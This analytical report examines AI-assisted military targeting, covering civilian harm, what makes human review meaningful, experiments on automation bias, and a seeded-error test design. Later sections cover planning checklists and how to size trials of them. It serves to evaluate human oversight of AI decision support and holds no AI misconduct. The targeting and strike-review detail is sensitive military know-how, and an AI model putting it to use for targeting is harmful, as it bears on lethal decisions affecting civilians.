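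Estimates can be wrong for years if nobody compares them with results. The New York Times obtained more than 1,300 confidential Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in the Middle East since 2014, and found deeply flawed intelligence and rushed targeting despite the checks. In one case, a "heavy object" that a man was dragging into a fighting position was a child. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever made the decision. Comparing predicted and actual deaths each year would test the estimates as a Brier score tests a forecaster.

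There is little evidence so far that AI has reduced civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced an early version of Maven in December 2017, and found no sign that it made civilians safer. Washington had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, so the increase in harm there may have had little to do with Maven. The early version also did much less than the system used in Iran.

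Shabibi also describes a 2019 attack in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. American helicopters fired on it, killing two men and maiming a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the people using Maven misjudged who was in the vehicle it had correctly detected.

Better software could lead to more civilian deaths if it makes strikes easier. If a new system halved civilian deaths per strike but commanders used it to carry out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

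## How could meaningful human judgment be assessed before deployment?

Admiral Cooper wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision about what to shoot (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). His statement covers who gives the approval, but not whether that person could recognise a wrong target in the time available or would refuse to approve it.

Human judgment is meaningful only if it could change what the system does. An armed force can test this before deployment by putting wrong recommendations into a realistic exercise and counting how many the reviewers reject. In experiments, people often accept wrong advice from software, although military participants may do so less than civilians.

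### What makes judgment meaningful?

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published the best-known account, which is about control rather than judgment. They proposed two conditions, tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, if a commander wants to spare civilians and a school bus drives into the area, the system should stop the attack. A system meets the tracing condition if at least one person who designs or uses it understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for the result.

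On this account, last-second human approval is neither sufficient nor always necessary. An operator who clicks "approve" without understanding the software does not satisfy the tracing condition. A torpedo that attacks without that approval could satisfy both conditions if its commander understood it well and it reliably avoided the wrong ships.

The theory doesn't define a passing standard, but examiners can test whether a system meets parts of it. To test tracking, they can show a reviewer the same building twice, once with an empty yard and once with children in the yard, and see whether the decision changes. To test tracing, they can ask everyone involved to predict how the system will behave and to say who would answer for a mistake, and fail the system if nobody names themselves.

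In 2020 the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) proposed more practical conditions. Commanders would limit the weapon's targets, search area and running time, much as the UN drafts suggest. They would also restrict where it is used, for example to places without civilians, and make sure that people can supervise it and intervene. An inspector can check most of these limits on paper, but finding out whether an operator would notice a problem in time requires a test with people.

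Software that recommends plans or targets affects which options a person considers. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, lists the erosion of "meaningful human deliberation" among the risks of using language models in military planning. Drinkall distinguishes software that helps commanders understand a situation from software that proposes what to do about it. An officer who picks one of three plans on a screen may never have thought of a fourth that the software left out. A test of deliberation should therefore check whether people raise options of their own.

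Two proposals from 2026 question whether the last approval is the right place to look for human judgment. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that "control" implies micromanaging machines that have little autonomy. They prefer "command", in the Western military sense in which a commander states a mission's purpose, acceptable risk and desired result, and leaves subordinates to work out the details. This describes how officers may direct highly autonomous systems, but it relies on trust. A commander can judge whether a lieutenant understood an order by questioning her, but needs test results to make that judgment about a machine.

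Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, looks at an earlier stage, when software combines reports from many sensors. Her concern is with agents built on language models, which can choose what data to collect and how to interpret it. In one of her examples, a radar measures a vehicle at 45 miles an hour, a camera measures one at 38, and the agent treats the two readings as one vehicle. If there were really two vehicles and one was an ambulance, the reviewer would still see a single military truck and have no reason to object. Davidovic concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents to combine data or manage battles where lives are at stake, now or in the foreseeable future. Her argument is theoretical, but it gives testers a good reason to put errors into the raw data as well as the final recommendation.

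Commanders also exercise judgment when they decide how confident a system must be before it recommends a target. Early reports said that Israeli officers had only seconds to review each target suggested by Lavender, a system used in Gaza. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think those reports were probably wrong, and that officers' use of Lavender reflected confidence levels their commanders had accepted. If so, testing only the officers who review targets would miss one of the most important decisions, the commanders' choice of confidence level.

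### Five conditions that a test can measure

These accounts differ on where judgment belongs, but wherever people exercise it, they need information, time, competence, authority and readiness to refuse. The table shows how examiners can measure each condition.

| Condition | What to measure | Result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Whether reviewers can find the evidence behind a recommendation, and its date | The screen does not show how old the evidence is |
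| Time | Minutes spent on each case, compared with the minutes a careful check takes | At wartime speed, most reviewers have too little time for a careful check |
| Competence | How well reviewers tell right targets from wrong ones without the software | They do no better than chance |
| Authority | What happens after a reviewer rejects a target | The strike goes ahead and nobody has to give a reason |
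| Readiness to refuse | Rejections of wrong targets when a commander is pressing for more strikes | Reviewers reject far fewer than they do without pressure |

If one condition is not met, the others can become useless. A skilled analyst with an hour to spare cannot correct a record she is not allowed to see, and a warning achieves little if commanders can ignore it, as they reportedly did before the Minab strike. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that control in general depends on a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.

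Reviewers should also be ready to refuse some lawful targets. Shereshevsky (2026) points out in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the laws of war permit attacks on enemy forces but do not require them. Armed forces used to leave many lawful targets alone partly because they could not find or attack them all. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. A test could include a lawful target that a sensible commander would spare, such as a minor supply shed beside a crowded market, and require reviewers to explain their decision.

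### How often do people accept wrong advice?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a security setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. Participants then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from what they were told was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

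People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20 percent of the time after receiving advice from the AI. The rate was 25 percent among people with a moderate background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people trust AI too much.

That may be true, but they counted every change of answer, including those that corrected a mistake. The figure for the most knowledgeable people is also less certain than the others, because only 25 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

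Other experiments measured the damage from bad advice more directly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study of 27 radiologists who rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study cannot show how the radiologists would have done without one.

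*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments in which participants identified enemies and civilians in simulated scenes and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. The robot's advice reduced their accuracy by about 20 percent. Participants were less willing to change their minds after identifying someone as a civilian than as an enemy. This is somewhat reassuring because it suggests people resist bad advice to kill more than bad advice to hold fire.

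AI advice can make people more accurate overall even when some of it is wrong. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people who checked legal cases with and without AI help. Those with help accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from correct advice than they lost from wrong advice. The study counted over-reliance only where aided reviewers followed a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided reviewers got right. The same rule makes sense for military tests, because people would get some difficult cases wrong with or without software.

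### Do military personnel do better?

Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the nine-country survey who had attended university. On the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of all AI-advised trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

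West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and that training may have helped them, but the comparison cannot prove it because the groups differed in other ways. The public took the survey three years before the cadets did. The cadets were also better at the task, answering 77 percent correctly in practice against 52 percent for the public, which is about what guessing would produce. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. But people with more knowledge and experience of AI were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice, which makes AI education a less convincing explanation.

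The study also measured the opposite error, algorithm aversion, or rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes disregarded correct information from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion rates of 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public.

Those rates almost certainly exaggerate distrust. Only about half the advice was correct, so a rate of 45 percent of all trials means people kept their first answer in nearly nine out of ten trials with correct advice. Many of them must have already agreed with the AI and had no reason to change their answer.

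*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, comes closer to real targeting. The study tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a close replica of an AI targeting system, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were reluctant to rely on the AI, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations of the AI's recommendations reduced this reluctance.

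Shereshevsky describes what appears to be the same research, which he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study.

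These results are good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to machines, but they do not show that soldiers catch the machine's mistakes. Suppose reviewers approve 80 percent of wrong targets from human analysts and 70 percent from software. They are more sceptical of the software, yet they still approve most of its errors. More detail could help reviewers spot errors, or it could make them more willing to approve. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed research on this problem in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary, the best remedies get people to check the output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

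Some people may ignore the software altogether. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that participants in realistic simulations did not necessarily give any weight to data from an AI system. A reviewer who ignores the software will not copy its mistakes or benefit from it. Together, the studies suggest that reliance varies a good deal with the task, the people and the display. An armed force therefore needs to test its own reviewers on the system it plans to use.

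### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

A 95 percent approval rate cannot settle whether reviewers are rubber-stamping a system's recommendations, as critics may say, or the system is accurate, as its manufacturer may say. If 95 percent of the recommendations are right, perfect reviewers would approve 95 percent of them and stop every wrong strike. Reviewers who approve everything without looking would stop none, yet their approval rate would be 100 percent, only five points higher.

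A lower approval rate is no better evidence of meaningful judgment. Suppose 160 of 200 recommendations are right. A reviewer who rejects 40 at random has the same 80 percent approval rate as a perfect reviewer, but on average catches only 8 of the 40 wrong ones. To tell these reviewers apart, testers have to know which recommendations were wrong.

### How to run the test

Testers can assess human judgment by mixing deliberately wrong recommendations with correct ones. An older experiment on computer-assisted command decisions, *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, offers a useful model. Participants practised until they got at least 70 percent of decisions right or had completed a second round of practice. They then made 50 decisions without help, 50 with advice that was always right, and finally 200 with advice that was wrong 40 times.

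A military version could work as follows:

1. **Choose the cases.** Use past or simulated targets whose true identity the testers know, and have specialists confirm that a careful person could detect each error from the evidence available.
2. **Assign reviewers at random.** One group sees the system's recommendations. The other sees the same possible targets and evidence, but without the system's labels, rankings or confidence scores.
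3. **Set a wartime pace.** Give reviewers the number of cases, interruptions and working hours they would face in a real campaign.
4. **Record what they do.** Log the time spent on each case, the evidence opened and every change of mind.
5. **Apply pressure.** In some sessions, have an officer playing the commander ask for more targets, and see whether the reviewers' rejections hold.
6. **Ask for reasons.** Interview reviewers straight afterwards about a sample of cases, including some they got right.

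The planted errors should resemble those that happen in practice, such as a clinic still labelled as a barracks two years after it was converted, or two vehicles that the software has merged into one. Obvious mislabelling would be too easy to spot. Some errors should come late in a session, when reviewers are tired and used to approving.

The pace of review can greatly change the test result. Reviewing 200 cases takes 20 hours at six minutes each, but only four hours at 1 minute 12 seconds each. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes how a fighter pilot supervising drones could miss a civilian aircraft wrongly listed as a threat because the pilot has too much else to do. Testers should run the test at both a slow and a fast pace. If reviewers catch most errors at six minutes a case but few at the faster pace, the unit needs more reviewers or a limit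 on recommendations per hour.

Review time alone is weak evidence of judgment. An expert may reject an obvious error in ten seconds, and someone else may look at a screen for five minutes without thinking. Review time is more informative when combined with a log of what the reviewer opened. If an analyst approved a target in 15 seconds without opening the satellite image, she cannot have checked the image.

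Testers can also use the log to check what reviewers say in interviews, because people often construct sensible reasons after the event. If an officer says he compared old and new photographs but the log shows he opened only one, his explanation is unreliable. The Australian Army Research Centre gave participants in a follow-up study an open-ended questionnaire immediately after the experiment, which leaves less time for memories to change. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) propose that commanders keep written accounts of their reasoning. These accounts would help testers most if commanders wrote them before learning whether their judgments were right.

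Testers should examine the unit's rules as well as its people. In 2003, Patriot air-defence missiles were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an organisational habit of relying on the automatic settings. If the rules require operators to trust the machine, a test that lets them ignore those rules will make them look more independent than they would be in war.

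### A worked example

Suppose an armed force tests a system that recommends 200 targets, of which 160 are right and 40 are wrong. Reviewers who see the system's recommendations reject 10 of the wrong targets and 8 of the right ones. A second group, which judges the same targets without seeing the recommendations, rejects 24 of the wrong targets and 16 of the right ones.

In this test, a hit means rejecting a wrong target, and a false alarm means rejecting a right one. The aided group's hit rate is 10/40, or 25 percent, and its false-alarm rate is 8/160, or 5 percent. The unaided group's rates are 24/40, or 60 percent, and 16/160, or 10 percent.

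The unaided group caught more errors but also rejected more good targets. A measure called d-prime helps to show whether it was better at telling them apart or merely readier to say no. The formula is:

d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, which is 0 for 50 percent, negative for lower percentages and positive for higher ones. A d-prime of 0 means people cannot tell right targets from wrong ones, and higher values mean they distinguish them better.

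| | Aided reviewers | Unaided reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets rejected | 10 of 40 (25%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Right targets rejected | 8 of 160 (5%) | 16 of 160 (10%) |
| z(hit rate) | −0.67 | 0.25 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −1.64 | −1.28 |
| d-prime | 0.97 | 1.53 |
| Targets approved | 182 | 160 |
| Wrong targets among those approved | 30 (16%) | 16 (10%) |

The aided reviewers were less willing to reject any target and worse at telling right targets from wrong ones. If they had kept their d-prime of 0.97 but rejected right targets as often as the unaided group did, they would have caught about 15 wrong targets. Greater willingness to reject would have prevented about 5 of their 14 extra errors, and the other 9 reflect poorer discrimination.

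Forty errors is a small sample, so the results are uncertain. The aided group caught 10 of 40, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 14 to 40 percent. The unaided group caught 24 of 40, which gives an interval of about 45 to 74 percent. The intervals do not overlap, so the aided group very probably catches fewer errors.

The 0.56 difference in d-prime is less certain, with an interval from roughly −0.15 to 1.28, so chance could explain it. The testers can be confident that the aided group lets more wrong targets through, but not that it has become worse at recognising them. They would need a test about three times as large to have a good chance of settling that. These intervals also assume that each decision is independent. If five tired people made most of the mistakes, the true uncertainty would be greater.

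The result is a strong reason not to deploy the system in this form. Human review is supposed to stop the system's errors, but reviewers who saw its advice missed three-quarters of them, and reviewers who worked without the advice caught more than twice as many. The next step would be to check the logs to see how often the aided reviewers opened the images. If they rarely did, the designers could hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a first judgment, then repeat the test. If they opened the images and still deferred to the system, they may need training, or the unit may need a second reviewer who never sees the advice.

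This comparison leaves out the system's help in finding targets. An unaided staff might have needed a week to find 200 possible targets. The commander could still use the software to find them, then give the list to reviewers who do not see the software's confidence scores.

### Weapons that decide after launch

For some autonomous weapons, a commander makes the last human decision before launch, so there is no reviewer to test. Testers could instead give commanders 40 mission plans, some with a deliberate fault, such as a busy road through the search area or conditions in which nobody has tested the weapon. They would then count how many of the faulty plans the commanders reject or correct.

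Commanders should also predict what the weapon will do. A commander might say there is a 5 percent chance that it will attack a civilian truck during a certain mission. Testers could then simulate the mission many times and use a Brier score to measure how accurate the predictions were. A commander whose predictions are no better than guesses does not understand the weapon well enough to judge when to use it. This comes close to what the tracing condition requires, and it fits Hepworth and colleagues' idea of command.

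If a simulated valley contains no school buses, commanders can earn an excellent score without anyone learning how the weapon responds to one.

### Software updates after approval

A test result applies to one version of the software and one way of displaying its advice. An update can make reviewers' experience misleading. For example, they may have learned that the system confuses buses with trucks, but the new version confuses clinics with barracks. The American directive on autonomous weapons requires a new approval after substantial changes, but a small change to the display could affect reviewers greatly without counting as substantial.

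Making software more accurate can weaken human review. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Suppose an update cuts wrong recommendations from 200 in 1,000 to 20, and reviewers come to trust the software so much that they catch 5 percent of errors instead of 25 percent. The number of errors that get through falls from 150 to 19, so the system is much safer, but the reviewers now catch only 1 error per 1,000 recommendations, down from 50.

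If the review is meant only to reduce mistakes, the update is an obvious success. But if the law requires or the public expects a person to judge each attack, the unit no longer meets that standard, and it should say so instead of citing the approval button as evidence that it does.

A practical rule would be for testers to keep a secret bank of test cases and run a short test after every update. They would run a full test if the number or type of errors changed noticeably, or if reviewers' hit rate fell below an agreed level. They would have to replace cases regularly, since reviewers remember them and developers may tune the software to them.

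### Reviewers who know they are being tested

Reviewers who expect seeded errors will look for them, so a poor result in an announced test is more convincing than a good one. The high error rate in the worked example, where one recommendation in five is wrong, also keeps reviewers alert. In service, only one in a hundred might be wrong. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching pictures for tools missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did.

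Using a realistic error rate makes the test much longer. If one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, reviewers would have to judge 4,000 recommendations to encounter 40 errors. At six minutes each, that is 400 hours of work, or 20 hours for each of 20 reviewers. An armed force that is about to let a system recommend thousands of strikes can spare that much time.

Testers can also hide errors in routine training over several months, so that reviewers do not know when they are being tested. Airport security services similarly insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. A screener who misses a fake image harms nobody, but a seeded error in a live targeting system could kill someone if a safeguard failed. Armed forces should therefore keep seeded errors in exercises that have no connection to real weapons.

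### Who sets the pass mark?

The manufacturer wants to sell the system, the programme office wants to field it and the unit wants to use it, so none of them should set the pass mark alone. Testers can measure how many wrong targets get through, but they have no special authority to decide how many are acceptable, which is a moral and political choice. A minister or senior civilian should make and sign that decision before the test, after hearing from commanders, lawyers and people who study civilian harm.

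A pass mark that compares aided reviewers with unaided ones is useful, but it is too easy to meet when both perform badly. If unaided reviewers catch 20 percent of wrong targets and aided reviewers catch 25 percent, the system passes even though aided reviewers miss 75 percent. Setting a fixed minimum for the share of wrong targets caught prevents this. But reviewers could meet that minimum by rejecting nearly everything, so the pass mark also needs to limit how often they reject correct targets.

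The pass mark should also allow for chance. If the minister wants good evidence that reviewers catch at least 80 percent of errors, catching 32 out of 40 is not enough, because the true rate could easily be lower. They would have to catch 37 for the 95 percent interval to lie entirely above 80 percent. Some errors also matter more than others, so a unit that catches 37 but misses all three schools should fail.

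## When does a checklist become a formality, and how could one be tested?

A checklist has become a formality when staff can complete it without learning anything that might change the plan. American officers have said that filling in forms this way is routine. In a small US Army experiment reported in 1992, teams seem to have adjusted their scores to fit the option they already preferred. Better design can make this harder, though every safeguard takes time or staff. The experiments on planning methods described here are too small to show whether a checklist changes plans, and a convincing experiment would need about 186 teams.

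### Completing the form instead of studying the problem

Sookermany and Slensvik (2026), in *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a "checklist effect" they have repeatedly seen while teaching at Norway's staff college. As templates and standard products take over planning, attention shifts from exploring the problem to finishing the process. Student teams that followed the standard steps often settled quickly on similar plans. Teams that spent longer on questions such as what keeps the adversary fighting, or how its leaders understand risk, reached markedly different conclusions about what the operation had to achieve.

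These are teachers' impressions, without counts, and a different conclusion isn't necessarily a better one. The teams also changed their view of the problem after someone asked them good questions, so the checklist effect is a better argument against long templates than against prompts. In *The Bureaucratization of the U.S. Military Decisionmaking Process*, Vego (2018) notes that the US Army's guidance lists 18 substeps for the first stage of planning alone, and warns that staffs can become "prisoners of the format".

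Too many forms can also lead people to lie. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) draws on discussions with scores of US Army officers and cites a 2002 study showing that company commanders had to provide 297 days of training a year but had only 256 days available. Officers could rarely admit that they had skipped some of it, so many reported that they had done it all. In one nine-man squad, the "smartest dude" took an online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate.

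Soldiers going on leave also had to complete a travel-risk form, partly to prevent deaths caused by lack of sleep. One officer said they clicked the answers that would get their leave approved. Officers at the Pentagon who received compliance data from the units knew much of it was wrong. Discussions like these can't establish how common false reports are, but commanders had 256 days for 297 days of required training, so any report that a unit completed all of it must have been false.

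A ministry that adds a new checklist should keep it short and drop an old form to make room. It could also have someone ask the questions in person. Wong and Gerras argue that most officers would be extremely uncomfortable telling a superior face to face that they had done training they had skipped, but less uncomfortable ticking a box to make the same claim.

### Writing answers to justify a choice

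The closest precedent for a trial of a planning checklist comes from the US Army's research institute. Fallesen, Carter and colleagues (1992), in *The Effects of Procedural Structure and Computer Support*, had 14 two-officer teams choose between a northern and a southern route for a division's attack. A panel of experts had already judged the southern route better. Four teams worked in their own way, five followed nine set steps with worksheets, and five followed similar steps on a computer.

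Eight of the ten teams with set steps chose the southern route, as did two of the four without them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The teams with set steps justified their choices significantly better. But the researchers also gave these teams the experts' list of important facts after the teams had drawn up their own. Observers judged that seven of these ten teams had adequate knowledge of tactics and the task, compared with one of the other four. The steps may therefore explain only part of the difference in justifications.

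The ten teams also had to score each route on several factors and add up the results. The two routes scored almost the same on measurable factors, such as expected losses of equipment. In all ten cases, the scores for matters of judgment, such as risk and flexibility, favoured the route the team eventually chose. Fallesen and colleagues thought that teams had skewed these scores to get the result they wanted. That is plausible, but a team that honestly considered the southern route less risky would also have given it a better score and chosen it.

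Staff usually favour one option before the procedure allows them to. Thirteen of the 14 teams reached a conclusion early. Peter Thunholm, a Swedish officer and psychologist, saw the same thing in his own experiments, where 90 percent of participants committed themselves too soon (*The Planning Under Time pressure model*, 2006).

However, five of the ten American teams with set steps later dropped their early favourite, four of them for the route the experts preferred. Staff should therefore get the checklist while they are still comparing options and before anyone has presented a favourite to the minister. After that, changing the plan means admitting a mistake in front of a superior.

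### Slowing urgent decisions

Shoffner, in *The Military Decision-Making Process*, complains that US Army units typically spend so long perfecting a plan that they have little time left to carry it out. An essay in Task & Purpose replies that the problem is how well staffs have trained with the process and with each other. Training surely helps, but it can't enable a staff with only one hour to complete a six-hour procedure.

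Staff who run short of time may drop the steps that challenge the plan. In *Development and Evaluation of an Intuitive Operations Planning Process*, Bruyn Martin, Bandali and colleagues (2006) watched two Canadian teams use the standard procedure under time limits. The teams skipped or cut short several steps, including checking whether their options would work, preparing for contingencies, and wargaming the finished plan.

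A shorter procedure can work just as well. Thunholm designed one in which staff develop and test a single option instead of comparing several. In two experiments, it led to significantly faster decisions, which were about as good as those from the traditional method in one experiment and better in the other. Thunholm was testing his own procedure, so results from other researchers would be more convincing. Wallin reports in *Rethinking Military Planning* that Swedish forces use it mainly at lower tactical levels, so it may not suit a ministry deciding whether to send troops abroad.

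An emergency version of a checklist could have just three questions. Could the other side mistake this for the start of an attack? Can we stop it once it has begun? What would we lose by waiting a day?

### Too much caution

Vego also complains that American planning manuals emphasise managing risk so much that caution seems to rank above boldness. He bases this on the manuals and does not measure what commanders decide. Still, as with reviews of new weapons, a checklist that leaves out the disadvantages of waiting will favour caution.

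In the earlier invented example of a naval exercise with a submarine-hunting drill near a rival's base, a specialist might estimate how likely the rival is to put its nuclear forces on alert in response. The staff would then work out the downsides of each option.

| Option | Chance of a nuclear alert | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the drill as planned | 10 percent | None beyond the budget |
| Move it 200 miles south | 4 percent | Two more days at sea |
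| Cancel it | 3 percent | Four crews cannot escort convoys until they train next spring |

Cancelling the drill would reduce the risk by seven percentage points. Moving it would reduce the risk by six and still train the crews, so moving it looks better once the staff considers the last column. If the staff looked only at the rival's reaction, it would cancel instead.

The question about inaction needs the same scrutiny as the others, since people who want to act will exaggerate the harm of waiting. The specialist who challenges the staff's view of the rival should also ask them what specific loss waiting would cause, and when. If they cannot name anything they would lose by waiting a month, they can probably wait.

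### Shifting blame downward

In 2017 two American destroyers based in Japan collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. GAO found that by June of that year, 37 percent of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based there had expired, including some for seamanship. That was more than five times the share it had reported two years earlier.

Certification was supposed to keep unready ships from sailing, but many sailed under a Risk Assessment and Mitigation Plan, a document that let them operate without the proper equipment and training. The Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) concluded that rising demand for ships had led commanders, staff and crews to rationalise shortcuts. These plans could be dangerous even when filled in honestly, because describing the risk had replaced doing the training.

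The U.S. Navy cancelled all these plans in October 2017. Someone must now notify a four-star fleet commander when a ship operates outside the surface force commander's guidance. Several senior officials must also approve any waiver for expired training, Stars and Stripes reported. That puts responsibility on people who can cancel a mission or find more time for training. Certification improved afterwards, but sailors still reported working 100 hours a week, so the stricter rules did not solve the shortage of time and people.

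Whoever signs a checklist answer should have the power to delay the action or supply what is missing. If a captain has to certify that a mission has enough interpreters, but a general decides how many to send, the captain's signature mainly determines whom an inquiry will blame.

### Seven design choices and what they cost

The table turns the replies to these objections into rules for a checklist. The numbers are suggestions to try out.

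| Design choice | How it could work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Few questions | Eight at most, and the ministry drops an old form for each new list | The list will miss some risks |
| Answers that can stop the action | Two or three questions state which answer blocks approval and who can overrule it | Some good plans will wait, and staff may shade their answers to pass |
| An owner who did not write the plan | A specialist on the rival asks the questions aloud and records the answers | Specialists are scarce and may not know the plan well |
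| Use before options narrow | Staff answer while they still have at least two options, and again before approval | They do some of the work twice |
| Recorded dissent | Anyone who disagrees can send the approving official 200 words that the planners cannot edit | A dissent may leak, and some people will write one only to protect themselves |
| A short version for emergencies | Staff answer three questions in ten minutes and complete the full list within three days | Officials may call ordinary decisions urgent |
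| Later audit | Each year a reviewer compares answers with events and tells the people who gave them | It takes years to reveal much, and people may give vague answers if they fear punishment |

Some of these choices conflict. For example, using an outside specialist makes the answers more honest but harder to get at night, so the emergency checklist may have to rely on whoever is on duty.

An audit should include operations in which nothing went wrong. Before the collisions, American ships in the western Pacific had been completing their missions successfully, and the *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* found that this had made past decisions look sound. An audit that started only after accidents would have missed years of lapsed training.

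The people who gave the answers also need to hear the results. One officer told Wong and Gerras that he had made hundreds of slides describing incidents for his superiors and had no idea where any of them went. Others reused old slides whenever a new incident looked similar.

### Turning a vague question into a gate

Almost any planning form could include the question "Has the staff considered how the rival might interpret this exercise?" A busy officer can write "yes" without thinking about it, and the exercise goes ahead whatever the answer.

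A go/no-go version could read:

*Has a specialist on the rival's forces, who did not help write this plan, estimated the chance that the rival will put nuclear forces on alert in response? If there is no estimate, or it is above 5 percent, the exercise cannot start until the planners have changed it and obtained an estimate of 5 percent or less, or the defence minister has approved it in writing.*

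Staff now have to find a particular kind of person and get a number from them. In the hypothetical naval case, an answer of 10 percent would block the drill near the base, while an answer of 4 percent would allow it further south. If the minister approves the original plan anyway, the record will show the minister's name instead of the lieutenant's.

A specialist under pressure could write 4 percent for everything, but an audit could eventually expose this. If a navy held 30 exercises a year and every estimate was 4 percent, it should see about four alerts in three years. A dozen would suggest that the estimates were far too low.

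The gate also covers only one danger, so the form should keep at least one open question, such as "What could go wrong that this list doesn't mention?"

### A trial with staff-college teams

Staff colleges are a good place to test a checklist because their students are officers who already plan fictional operations in teams. The Swedish Defence University's *AI tested in military operational planning exercise* (2025) describes a test of planning methods that was run during a three-week exercise in Norway without disrupting it. Three teams worked on the same scenario, one with the standard NATO method, one with that method and AI support, and one with a different method and AI support. Because only one team used each method, the organisers could not separate the effect of the method from the ability of the team.

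A larger trial could work as follows:

1. Every team gets the same scenario, the same deadline and the same AI tools.
2. After an hour, each team submits a page listing its options and its current favourite.
3. The organisers randomly give half the teams the checklist. They tell the others to review their plan and allow them the same amount of time.
4. All teams submit a final plan.
5. Experts who do not know which teams had the checklist rate the final plans, after someone has removed any mention of it.

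The control teams need the extra time too. Otherwise, the trial might show only that people improve a plan when they have longer to think.

The researchers would count the options each team considered and record whether the team changed its plan. Before the trial, they should define what counts as a change, such as a different place, time, force or target, or a decision to cancel. Expert ratings of the plans are essential because a checklist could lead teams to make good plans worse. Two experts should rate each plan separately so that the researchers can check how closely the ratings agree.

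The college could test for excessive caution by writing two versions of the scenario, one in which the obvious plan would alarm the rival and another in which the plan is harmless and delay would make things worse. A good checklist should change more plans in the first version than in the second. If it changes just as many in both, it has probably made teams more hesitant without improving their judgment.

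AI tools could also distort the results. War on the Rocks reports that students at the US Marine Corps staff college have already used a language model in several planning exercises. The researchers should record whether teams have a model write their checklist answers, since that would be the easiest way to complete the form without thinking.

### How many teams would it take?

Suppose that 30 percent of teams without the checklist alter their plan, and that the checklist raises this to 50 percent. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (the power of the trial). They also accept a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference in either direction when there is none (two-sided significance). The standard formula for the number of teams in each group is:

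n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5))² ÷ (0.5 − 0.3)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level, the 0.84 from the 80 percent power, and 0.4 is the average of the two rates. The terms inside the large brackets add to about 1.93. Squaring that gives about 3.72, and dividing by 0.04 gives 93 teams per group, or 186 in total.

The answer depends heavily on the size of the effect:

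| Teams that alter their plan without the list | Teams that alter it with the list | Teams needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 40 percent | 356 |
| 30 percent | 50 percent | 93 |
| 30 percent | 60 percent | 42 |

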